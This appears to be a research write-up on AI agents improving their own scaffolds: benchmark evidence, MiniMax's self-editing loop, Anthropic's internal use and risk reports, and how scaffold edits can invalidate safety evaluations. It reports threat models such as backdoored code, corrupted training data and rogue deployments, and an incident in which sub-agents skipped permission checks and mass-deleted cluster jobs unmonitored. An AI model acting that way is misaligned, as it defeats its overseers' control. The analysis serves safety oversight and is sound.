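On Terminal-Bench, the evidence that gains carry over is poor. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to attempt the tasks, analyse the records and edit the scaffold. The scaffold started with a single command-line tool, and ten rounds over about 32 hours raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex, a scaffold built by engineers, scored 71.9%.

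This result comes from one run. Lin, Liu and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for editing and for the final score, and they reported whichever of the ten versions scored best on them. When they moved the finished scaffold to SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.6%, against 75.2% for the bare scaffold, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The edits still had some value on the new tasks, because the finished scaffold used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

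The scaffold carried over better to other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points from it, two other models gained 6.3 and 5.1, and GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 at each of two reasoning settings, one lower and one higher than the setting used in editing. But these tests reused the original 89 tasks, so anything in the scaffold specific to those tasks could have helped every model.

Lin, Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the scaffold separately. The new memory alone added 5.6 points, the new tools 3.3, and the code that checks the agent's work 2.2. The new system prompt (the standing instructions) alone lowered the score by 2.3. The three useful parts would add up to 11.1 points if their effects were independent, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. The gain was smaller because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks, so additional good edits can add less and less.

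The editing model was also poor at predicting which tasks its edits would break. It had to predict the effects of each round of edits, and it anticipated about half of the fixes but only 11% of the tasks that went from passing to failing. A harmful edit would often come with a sincere and plausible explanation of why it should help.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on tasks that were not used to improve the scaffold. It divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark, into 45 tasks for editing the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the final test, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the edits.

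That is the most direct evidence against large general gains, but it has limits. With 34 tasks and two runs, one more successful attempt raises a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the experiment could miss an improvement of a few points. Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the method than the original, with five rounds instead of ten and one attempt per task instead of at least two. Even on the tasks used to edit the scaffold, their version raised GPT-5.4's score by only 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the original experiment.

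Their other objection is that editing a scaffold requires running the tasks many times, and simply attempting each task several times might help as much for the same computing effort. Wang and colleagues compared five attempts at each task with five rounds of scaffold editing. When the models had no test results to learn from, making five separate attempts and having the model choose the best raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%. Scaffold editing lowered it to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell by more than 5 points. When test results were available, editing reached 69.7% with a single attempt per task, while picking any passing attempt out of five reached 82.0%.

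The second comparison puts scaffold editing at a disadvantage. Picking the passing attempt requires the benchmark's own tests, which an agent would seldom have in real work. Repeated attempts also mean running every new task five times, while most of the compute for a scaffold edit is spent once. Which method wins also matters little for safety, because an agent that can edit its scaffold could add a rule to try each task five times and keep the best result, and so could get the 4-point gain from repeated attempts too.

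### Do stronger models gain less?

Results from weaker models overstate the concern if frontier models have less to gain from a better scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by separately varying the model that does the tasks and the model that edits the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-sized Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6. The weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4. It had the most room to improve, but it loaded the relevant saved instructions only about a quarter of the time and followed them less and less as a task went on.

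Lin, Wu and colleagues think that the strong model was close to the highest score it could reach. If so, it might gain more on a harder benchmark. *Evo-Harness* (2026) found the opposite pattern on CL-Bench, which covers several kinds of reasoning and practical tasks. Three versions of Claude Opus gained between 3.7 and 4.5 points, while two open-weight models gained about 1 point each. Gains were largest on tasks with a repeatable procedure. On tasks that involve discovery and simulation, Opus 4.6 did worse than before, possibly because the new guidance was too specific.

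In both studies, a strong Claude model gained a few points from a better scaffold. Their results differ on whether weaker models gain more, which probably depends on whether the weaker model can follow the new instructions and whether the stronger one still has much to learn from the tasks.

In experiments by Lin, Wu and colleagues, it made little difference which model edited the scaffold. The average gains from the best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On one benchmark, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced more useful edits than Claude Opus 4.6. In Evo-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, the best and worst editors were more than 10 points apart. This is probably because Lin, Wu and colleagues let the editors change only saved skills, prompts and memories, while Huang and colleagues let them write new tools and control code. A small model can write down a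 lesson as well as a large one, but it may not be able to build a good web-search tool. If so, a company that allows only text edits could have a small model it trusts more do the editing, with little loss in performance.

### Starting from a mature scaffold

Wang and colleagues also tested scaffolds that engineers had already developed extensively. They used EdgeBench, where agents learn to play long games such as NetHack and to run simulated theme parks and transport companies. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex for GPT-5.4. In one condition, the agent kept improving its solution for 12 hours with the original scaffold. In the other, the agent also had 12 hours, but the same model could revise the scaffold at regular intervals.

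Scaffold editing raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Both conditions had the same time limit, so these gains of 6.4 and 3.9 points don't simply reflect extra attempts. However, they are averages over five games and two runs, and the effect varied by game. Claude's NetHack score rose by 17 points, while its score on a tactical war game fell by 2.

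The gains were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent must work out. Wang and colleagues started with VISTA, a strong scaffold for visual games, and turned off its memory updates. They let the agent edit the scaffold while it played. The score on 25 public games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Restoring VISTA's memory updates accounted for 16 of the 34 points Claude gained, and the rest came from letting the agent also change its skills, tools and other parts of the scaffold. The agents wrote tools that compared successive images or kept track of the game's states, and some of these tools let them solve games that no other set-up had solved.

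In both experiments the agent adapted its scaffold to a single game, with constant feedback on its score, so the results are little evidence of whether the same edited scaffold would help with another game. But the setup resembles a common situation in AI research, where an agent might spend days on one measurable problem, such as making a training program run faster. The agent could gain a lot there from a scaffold that is useless for anything else.

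Comparing finished scaffolds also gives some idea of how much room for improvement remains. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, ran Qwen-3.8-27B on 1,247 command-line tasks under three existing scaffolds, with the same number of attempts under each. It solved 18.2%, 20.0% and 22.9% of the tasks. The best scaffold had an advantage, because it reported when a finished answer had failed the tests and let the model continue. The model solved 28.2% of the tasks under at least one scaffold. Part of that increase comes from having three times as many attempts, but it also suggests that scaffolds with similar scores can succeed on different tasks.

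The gap can be much wider, depending on the model and the tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran the ARC-AGI-3 games without any scaffold editing. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 under Codex and 21.1 under VISTA with its memory updates off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same under Claude Code (44.3) as under that version of VISTA (43.3). Terra's 16.5-point difference shows that a capable model can perform far below its potential under a decent general-purpose scaffold, at least on unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't measure self-improvement, because people built all three scaffolds.

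### A plausible gain for a frontier model

For a frontier model that starts from a mature scaffold, a lasting gain of about zero to five percentage points seems plausible on familiar work such as programming. The low end comes from the unseen Terminal-Bench tasks. The high end is close to the 5.1-point lead over Codex in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, which probably overstates the gain because the final score was measured on the same tasks used to edit the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6's gain of 2.6 points on SWE-bench falls in between.

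Based on the EdgeBench results, a reasonable central guess is that a better scaffold adds 4 to 6 points on unfamiliar work with clear and frequent feedback. ARC-AGI-3 shows that gains of 15 to 35 points are possible, and these are most likely where the existing scaffold lacks a tool or a form of memory that the tasks depend on. Engineers may not know in advance which tasks those are.

These ranges are judgements based on a handful of experiments, and the true figure could lie outside them. Researchers often report the best version they found, which pushes published gains up. But an AI company could see larger gains, because it could run many more rounds than any of these experiments, with a stronger editor and private tasks closer to its own work. A scaffold that is mature for one model may also suit its successor poorly, so each new model could bring another round of easy gains.

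To get a better estimate, a company would need to let a frontier model edit the scaffold its researchers use, repeat the whole process several times, and score the results on tasks not used during the editing. None of the experiments here did all three.

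## Do AI companies already let models improve their own tools?

At least one company does. In March 2026, MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, announced that its M2.7 model had edited a programming scaffold for more than 100 rounds without human direction. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's new code, which is different from running an improvement loop.

When a company says that its AI helps to build itself, it may mean any of three things. A model may write code that people review before it is used. It may maintain the tools that agents work with, including its own, such as saved instructions, memory files and search programs. Or it may run a closed improvement loop, in which it decides which edits to keep and nobody intervenes between rounds. A company could have a model write nearly all of its software and still decide what to build, test and release, whereas in a closed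 loop the model makes some of those decisions.

Almost every published figure on this work comes from the company that did it, usually without enough detail for anyone else to check.

### M2.7's hundred rounds

MiniMax asked M2.7 to improve "a model's programming performance" on one of the company's internal scaffolds. In each round, M2.7 analysed records of failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran the tests, compared the results, and kept or reverted the change. MiniMax reports that performance on its internal tests rose by 30%.

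MiniMax describes three kinds of change that helped:

- M2.7 searched systematically for the best combination of sampling settings, which control how the software picks each next word from the model's predictions. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and the frequency and presence penalties discourage words that the model has already used.
- It wrote more specific guidelines for how the model should go about its work.
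- It added loop detection and other improvements to the code that runs the agent.

None of these changes is unusual. The sampling settings are numbers, so an ordinary search program could have tuned them without a language model. The other changes resemble those that MiniMax M2.5, an earlier model from the same company, made in Self-Harness. If the internal scaffold couldn't detect loops before M2.7 started, it was probably fairly basic, like the scaffolds that had the largest published gains.

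### What MiniMax did not disclose

MiniMax does not name the tests, say how many tasks they contain, or give the starting score. It is also unclear whether the 30% improvement is relative or in percentage points. If the model began by solving 40% of the tasks, it would end at 52% under the first reading and 70% under the second.

The number of tasks matters because a loop with 100 rounds has 100 chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the agent has an even chance of solving each one, and none of the edits has any effect. The best score in 100 rounds would still be about 62 or 63 out of 100, which would look like a 25% improvement. With 1,000 tasks, the best score would be only about 54%. Luck would matter less on a real test, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. But without the size of the test, or a score on tasks not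 used in the loop, nobody outside MiniMax can tell how much of the gain is real.

It is also unclear which model's performance improved. MiniMax specifies on its model card that "an internal version of M2.7" did the editing, but says in the announcement only that "a model" got better at programming. MiniMax offers the experiment as an example of a model improving its own scaffold, so the model that got better was probably M2.7 or a close relative. If it was a different model, the experiment was closer to the outside editing in Meta-Harness.

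The announcement also describes no safeguards, such as limits on which files M2.7 could change, protection for the scoring code, or a human review of the final scaffold before it was used. MiniMax may have had some, since a product announcement is an unlikely place to list them. M2.7 itself compared the scores and decided which edits to keep, whereas Self-Harness uses a fixed rule. An untrusted model in M2.7's place could therefore have kept an edit for reasons unrelated to the score.

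The model may also have influenced the tests. MiniMax writes that its internal scaffold collects feedback, builds sets of test tasks from it, and uses them to keep revising its own structure, skills and memory. MiniMax does not say whether the 30% gain was on tests of this kind. If it was, the scaffold helped produce both the edits and the tests used to evaluate them.

### Tools for training the next model

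MiniMax also had an internal version of M2.7 build, under human direction, a scaffold for the company's researchers. This work may matter more than the 100-round loop because the researchers use the scaffold to develop new models.

MiniMax gives the example of its reinforcement learning team, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data and starts the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, looks for bugs, analyses the measurements, fixes code and submits the fixes for merging. Researchers step in only for critical decisions and discussions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30–50% of this workflow. While developing M2.7, the company also let the model update its own memory and write dozens of skills (saved instructions for particular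 jobs) to help with these experiments.

Once an edited scaffold has helped train a model, restoring the old scaffold does not fully undo the edit. For example, if a bad edit led the agent to prepare the training data incorrectly, restoring the old scaffold would not change the new model's weights.

MiniMax also presents M2.7's results in 22 machine-learning competitions as a step towards self-improvement. M2.7 worked under a simple scaffold that MiniMax had designed, and after each round it wrote notes and criticised its own results. MiniMax reports that in three 24-hour trials, M2.7 won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. The notes helped M2.7 improve its competition entries, so the result is better evidence of skill at machine learning, which a model needs for AI research, than of skill at editing scaffolds.

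### How much of Anthropic's code does Claude write?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer.

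Software companies usually review a change before merging it into the code that everyone at the company shares. But the 80% figure measures only who wrote the code, not how carefully anyone reviewed it. The rise in lines per engineer is a reason for some concern, because if engineers still do the reviewing, each has more to read than before.

Claude Code is Anthropic software, so Claude has probably written much of the recent code in the scaffold it runs under. The 80% figure doesn't establish this because it covers the whole codebase. Even if Claude had written all the recent code in Claude Code, the loop would not be closed as long as people chose the changes and decided when to release them.

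A model that writes most of a company's code has many more opportunities to alter its own scaffold than one that only answers questions. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's own models, Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, these include hiding backdoors in code to help future models, corrupting those models' training data, and running a persistent rogue deployment inside the company.

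### Model 2

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for coding, generating data and other agent work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic states in its August report, which covers events up to 15 July, that staff use its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production codebases.

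One of those models, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is available only inside the company. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which outsiders can use only by invitation. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing development broadly.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On a general index of capability, it leads by only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. All these scores are self-reported. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, which suggests that the research test is noisy or measures something other than general ability, so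 Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 may exaggerate the difference.

Thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, or may consider it too dangerous or too useful to competitors to release. The public can't test Model 2, and the people using it work on Anthropic's software. Such a model could therefore improve the company's scaffolds without outsiders learning how capable the resulting agents were.

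An outside review of the Risk Report would help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request one, but thezvi notes that it has not.

### Agents that nobody was monitoring

The Risk Report also discloses that Anthropic once lost track of some of its own agents. The security blog ai.rud.is gives the fullest account in its commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

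An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was neither logging this employee's use of AI nor covering it with automated monitoring. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started several sub-agents with an option that skips permission checks. The sub-agents were not monitored either. Anthropic found out about them when one deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster.

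Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

As far as Anthropic has disclosed, no agent was trying to improve its scaffold. But the old instructions were part of a scaffold, and they were enough to remove a restraint from agents with access to sensitive resources. The mass deletion was also easy to notice. If the sub-agents had quietly edited their own instructions instead, the company might not have looked for them and would have had no record of what they changed.

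This also limits what a company can report about itself. Anthropic can describe only the internal use it knows about, and it has missed serious problems before. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

Some of the gap has since closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, says the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

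The concern also applies to other AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. It concluded, according to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR's access to all four companies makes this better evidence than a company's description of itself. However, the finding concerns what the agents could do, and does not establish that any of these companies lets a model run a closed improvement loop.

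### Faster research, but not twice as fast

According to Benzinga, Anthropic's Risk Report describes internal research as significantly faster with AI assistance. But the company does not yet believe that AI has doubled the speed of its research, even if Claude writes more than 80% of its code.

The two claims are compatible because research involves more than writing code. Suppose coding takes up half of a team's time, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The team would still need 55% of the original time, so its work overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast. MiniMax's figures imply a similar limit. If M2.7 handles 30–50% of the workflow, measured by time, the work could be at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast, even if the model did its part instantly.

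Anthropic gives a similar assessment of a more recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, in its September 2026 evaluation. It judges that the model remains well below the capability of the company's researchers and engineers, and that the model's speed-up of AI research is in line with current trends. Anthropic says METR's external testing produced consistent findings.

These judgements are hard to verify because many of the tests are too easy for current models. The ai.rud.is commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Anthropic has had this problem since at least February, when, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Staff can also misjudge how much faster AI makes them, since they seldom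 do the same work with and without it.

A model doesn't have to match human researchers to run an improvement loop. M2.7 ran one, even though MiniMax's own comparison ranks it below Claude Opus 4.6 at machine learning, and Anthropic has since built stronger models than Opus 4.6. So whether a company runs such a loop depends more on what the company allows than on how capable its models are.

A loop can also finish long before the next risk report. At the pace of the experiment in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, 100 rounds would take about two weeks. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so an agent's scaffold could go through hundreds of versions between reports.

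## When does a changed scaffold undo an earlier safety evaluation?

A company tests a model under one scaffold and then relies on the result for months. The result stops being a good reason for confidence once nobody can rule out that scaffold edits have raised the agent's capability by more than the safety margin, even if nobody has shown that they did. That margin is the gap between the measured capability and the level at which the company would no longer consider its safeguards sufficient.

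If a model solved 30% of a set of dangerous tasks in March and its scaffold was then edited, the 30% is still an accurate record of the March test, but we can no longer use it to draw conclusions about the agent running in April.

### Four premises

Companies rarely write out the whole argument, but it usually needs four premises:

1. The company tested the model under a scaffold *h*₀ and drew out nearly everything the model could do.
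2. The resulting score, *S*, was below a threshold, *T*.
3. Any gain before the next test will be smaller than the safety margin, *T* − *S*.
4. The safeguards will stay as strong, relative to the agent, as they were on the day of the test.

The premises about capability fit into one condition. Let *e* stand for the ability that the test missed and *G* for the gain before the next test. The argument works as long as

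*S* + *e* + *G* < *T*.

A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The original 2023 policy had tried to quantify this distance with a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but Anthropic dropped that number in October 2024. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it could not predict such buffers with confidence with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capability rose smoothly with scale. But a scaffold edit can raise capability with no change in scale, so a buffer defined by scaling would not account for the gain.

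The same revision lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late and argued that the extra days had improved its elicitation. In the condition above, a longer interval makes *e* smaller and *G* larger, which is worthwhile if *G* grows slowly.

Capability usually grows slowly when the gains come from engineers and training runs. A training run also produces a new model with a new name, which prompts the company to test again. An improvement loop can edit the scaffold fifty times without a training run or a new model name, so it doesn't give the company that prompt. The assumption of slow gains therefore fails first. The claim of good elicitation soon goes out of date too, because *h*₀ is no longer the agent's best scaffold.

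The premise about safeguards can fail even if no edit touches a safeguard. Suppose a team has time to read 200 agent sessions a week because the old agent gives up on most jobs within an hour. If a new agent works through the night, its records will be far longer, and the same team will have time to read fewer of them. Or the company may have given the old agent access to a sensitive system because it always failed at the long series of steps that misuse would require. The new agent might be able to complete those steps.

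When an untrusted model proposes edits to its own scaffold, it also influences how quickly its capability approaches the bound the company is trying to place on it. Engineers who improve a scaffold, by contrast, know that they are doing so and can wait for a test.

### A year's margin, gone in four days

In a hypothetical example, an agent scores 30 on a company's test of dangerous capability, where the threshold is 50. The company tests every six months and expects gains of 5 points a quarter, so it expects a score of 40 at the next test and 50 in a year. Then the agent runs an improvement loop that raises its score by 15 points, to 45, in two days.

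| Time since the test | No loop | One run of the loop | Repeated runs, each gaining half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Day 2 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Day 4 | 30 | 45 | 52.5 |
| 3 months | 35 | 50 | about 65 |
| 6 months | 40 | 55 | about 70 |

One run leaves the agent 5 points below the threshold of 50, but it makes nine months of expected progress in two days. The ordinary gain is 5 points a quarter, so the agent reaches 50 after three months, and the company finds out three months after that. This timeline may be a little pessimistic, because some of the ordinary gains the company expected would have been scaffold improvements that the loop has already made.

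Repeated runs are more worrying. If every run gains a fraction *r* of what the previous one gained, the total gain approaches 15/(1 − *r*) points, which exceeds the 20-point margin if *r* is above 1/4. If *r* is 1/2, the agent passes the threshold on the fourth day. Most editors in Evo-Bench found their best ideas early, so *r* could well be small, but the published experiments don't establish its value for a frontier model working on a mature scaffold.

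Testing more often would not help much. With monthly tests, the company would expect a gain of less than 2 points between tests, but the loop would still add 15 points in two days. The company would have to test in response to changes to the scaffold rather than on a fixed schedule.

The margin may also be smaller than it looks. If 30 is the pass rate on 100 independent tasks, its standard error is about 4.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 39. If so, a single run would take the agent to 54.

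However, 15 points is a large gain. For a mature scaffold on familiar work, a gain of zero to five points seems plausible, and a 20-point margin would still be sufficient. The example therefore fits better where the scaffold lacks something important.

### Would a thorough test have found the ability already?

A defender of the old evaluation could object that a scaffold only reveals what a model can already do. Because the weights have not changed, any ability that appears after an edit must have been there before, and a thorough test would have found it. On this view, the error was in *e*, not *G*, and the remedy is better testing at the start.

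The objection holds under fairly strict conditions. The test scaffold must already have the tools the agent will have later, the agent must get at least as much computation and time in the test as in use, and the evaluators must have made a serious effort to tune the set-up. Any obstacle that a later edit removes would then have been absent from the test too. For example, a rule to read every page of results would add nothing if the agent had already followed that rule in the test. A company that tests a model under the best of many scaffolds can reasonably treat small scaffold improvements as covered by the evaluation.

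The objection does not apply to new tools, such as the text classifier in Hebbar and colleagues' system, because they give the agent something that the tested agent did not have. A safety decision depends on what the agent can do with the tool, even if the model always had the ability to use it.

A new scaffold can also undo an earlier safety evaluation by letting the agent search for longer. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. A test that allows five attempts will find a solution only about 5% of the time, so the evaluators will probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The agent also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy if the goal is a faster program and hard if it is a sound research plan. Evaluators could run 500 attempts themselves, but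 each task would take a hundred times as much compute, and they would have to guess how long agents will later search.

Real evaluations have also been less thorough than the objection requires. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It believed that the risk of missing much was low, and its methods have probably improved since. But *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes a later document, published with Claude Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic called it plausible that models with "highly effective scaffolding" were not very far from being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This suggests that Anthropic did not think its tests had already counted everything a scaffold could add.

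A test can also be thorough enough for one threat but not for another. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 revision required elicitation to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. A small group trying to build a weapon with a public model has limited money and skill, but an agent inside the company that built the model may have months to work and far more computation.

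### Sixteen answers about the next three months

Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low, on the grounds that the model was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating such work.

The company's tests gave little evidence of a margin. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite of AI research problems. Another suite used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which doesn't prove equivalence but means that this test couldn't rule it out.

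Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey had the advantage of addressing *G* directly, whereas most evaluations measure only the agent that exists at the time of testing. Anthropic also included staff from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative.

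Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Staff said it could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself, did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities, lacked taste, and had trouble revising its plans when new information arrived. A better scaffold might narrow some of these gaps, for example by storing notes about the organisation, but it is harder to see how it would give the model taste.

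The survey also covered only the next three months, while Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between reports. The forecast about Opus 4.6 expired by the end of May at the latest, and the next regular report came in August. Anthropic published a separate risk report in April, but it was on Claude Mythos Preview.

### What METR thought of the survey

METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems that would remain even after the corrections Anthropic was expected to make.

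The most serious problem is that the lowest probability staff could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, and METR worried that staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

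The wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was a main input into ruling a higher risk level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also doubted that staff could make this kind of estimate, because its earlier experiments with software developers had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their own work. It especially doubted that staff could judge the most that could be elicited from a model they had spent little time with. This may be the most serious problem for a self-improving agent, because people learn little from working with a model under today's scaffold about what it would do under a very different one.

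METR considered the small number of respondents a minor issue. That seems right, since 160 answers of "less than 50%" would leave almost as much uncertainty as 16.

In May, METR (2026) recommended that readers use its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first published it. The original review contains two further criticisms. Anthropic counted one of the five people it contacted among those who did not believe the model met the threshold, although that person had never directly answered the question. The survey had also asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its report. Staff who doubted that modest improvements would be enough were not judging the effect of a hundred rounds of self-editing.

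METR also questioned the threshold. Even if AI cannot fully automate research, it could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people set the direction. Progress might then speed up enough to create the same dangers. If so, Anthropic's *T* was too high, and the true margin was smaller than the report implied.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Public use is in effect a large, unplanned elicitation effort, since many outside developers build scaffolds for a released model and a dramatic jump in capability would be hard to keep quiet. But this evidence arrives only after the company has been using the model for months, and there is none for a model that never leaves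 the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### What policies and laws require after an edit

The current version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers internal deployment. Anthropic's regular reports must include any internal model that the company determines could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes every internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines this between reports, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

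These rules apply to models. An improvement loop changes only the scaffold, and Anthropic has already analysed the model. Anthropic could decide that the combination poses much greater risk and report on it, but the policy does not list a scaffold change as a reason to check. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that decision, and it has no deadline for deciding.

An earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, came closer. It called for a new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the scale of training) or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a category that would naturally include better scaffolds. That rule would still have been hard to apply to a self-improvement loop, because it measured enhancements in months. The agent in the example above made nine months of expected progress in two days, and it is unclear which of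 those periods would have counted.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. This review is useful, but it happens before the agent can edit anything. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities could change suddenly with scale, which is a different danger from a sudden change at the same scale.

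Four other texts deal with the same problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are company policies like Anthropic's. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties that the EU AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. SB 53 is a California law that applies to large frontier developers. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below describe versions from 2025, and later versions may differ. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

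| Text | Covers internal use? | Does a scaffold change trigger a new test? | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, if an internal model's risks clearly exceed those already reported | Not named as a trigger | Reports every 3–6 months, plus the 30-day rule | Company leaders decide; outside review only in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, for major agents used only inside the company | Possibly, as a significant change to how the company deploys the model | No fixed interval | An internal advisory group and company leaders; outside tests in some cases |
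| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, for large-scale internal use after a model reaches certain research-automation levels | Not named; faster progress can lead to earlier tests | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Internal councils |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Unsettled | Often, since new tools or more computation can require an updated report | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models on the market | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases |
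| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Depends on how the developer defines a substantial modification | Summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state receives the summaries; the law requires no outside audit |

The two company frameworks account for parts of the problem. In its 2025 version, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, in effect accepting that *e* is greater than zero. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each dangerous capability level, so that a test should give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. It can also test more often if progress might be fast enough to cross this buffer between tests. This is very close to the margin condition, but the company has to notice the faster progress between tests, when it has the least information about it.

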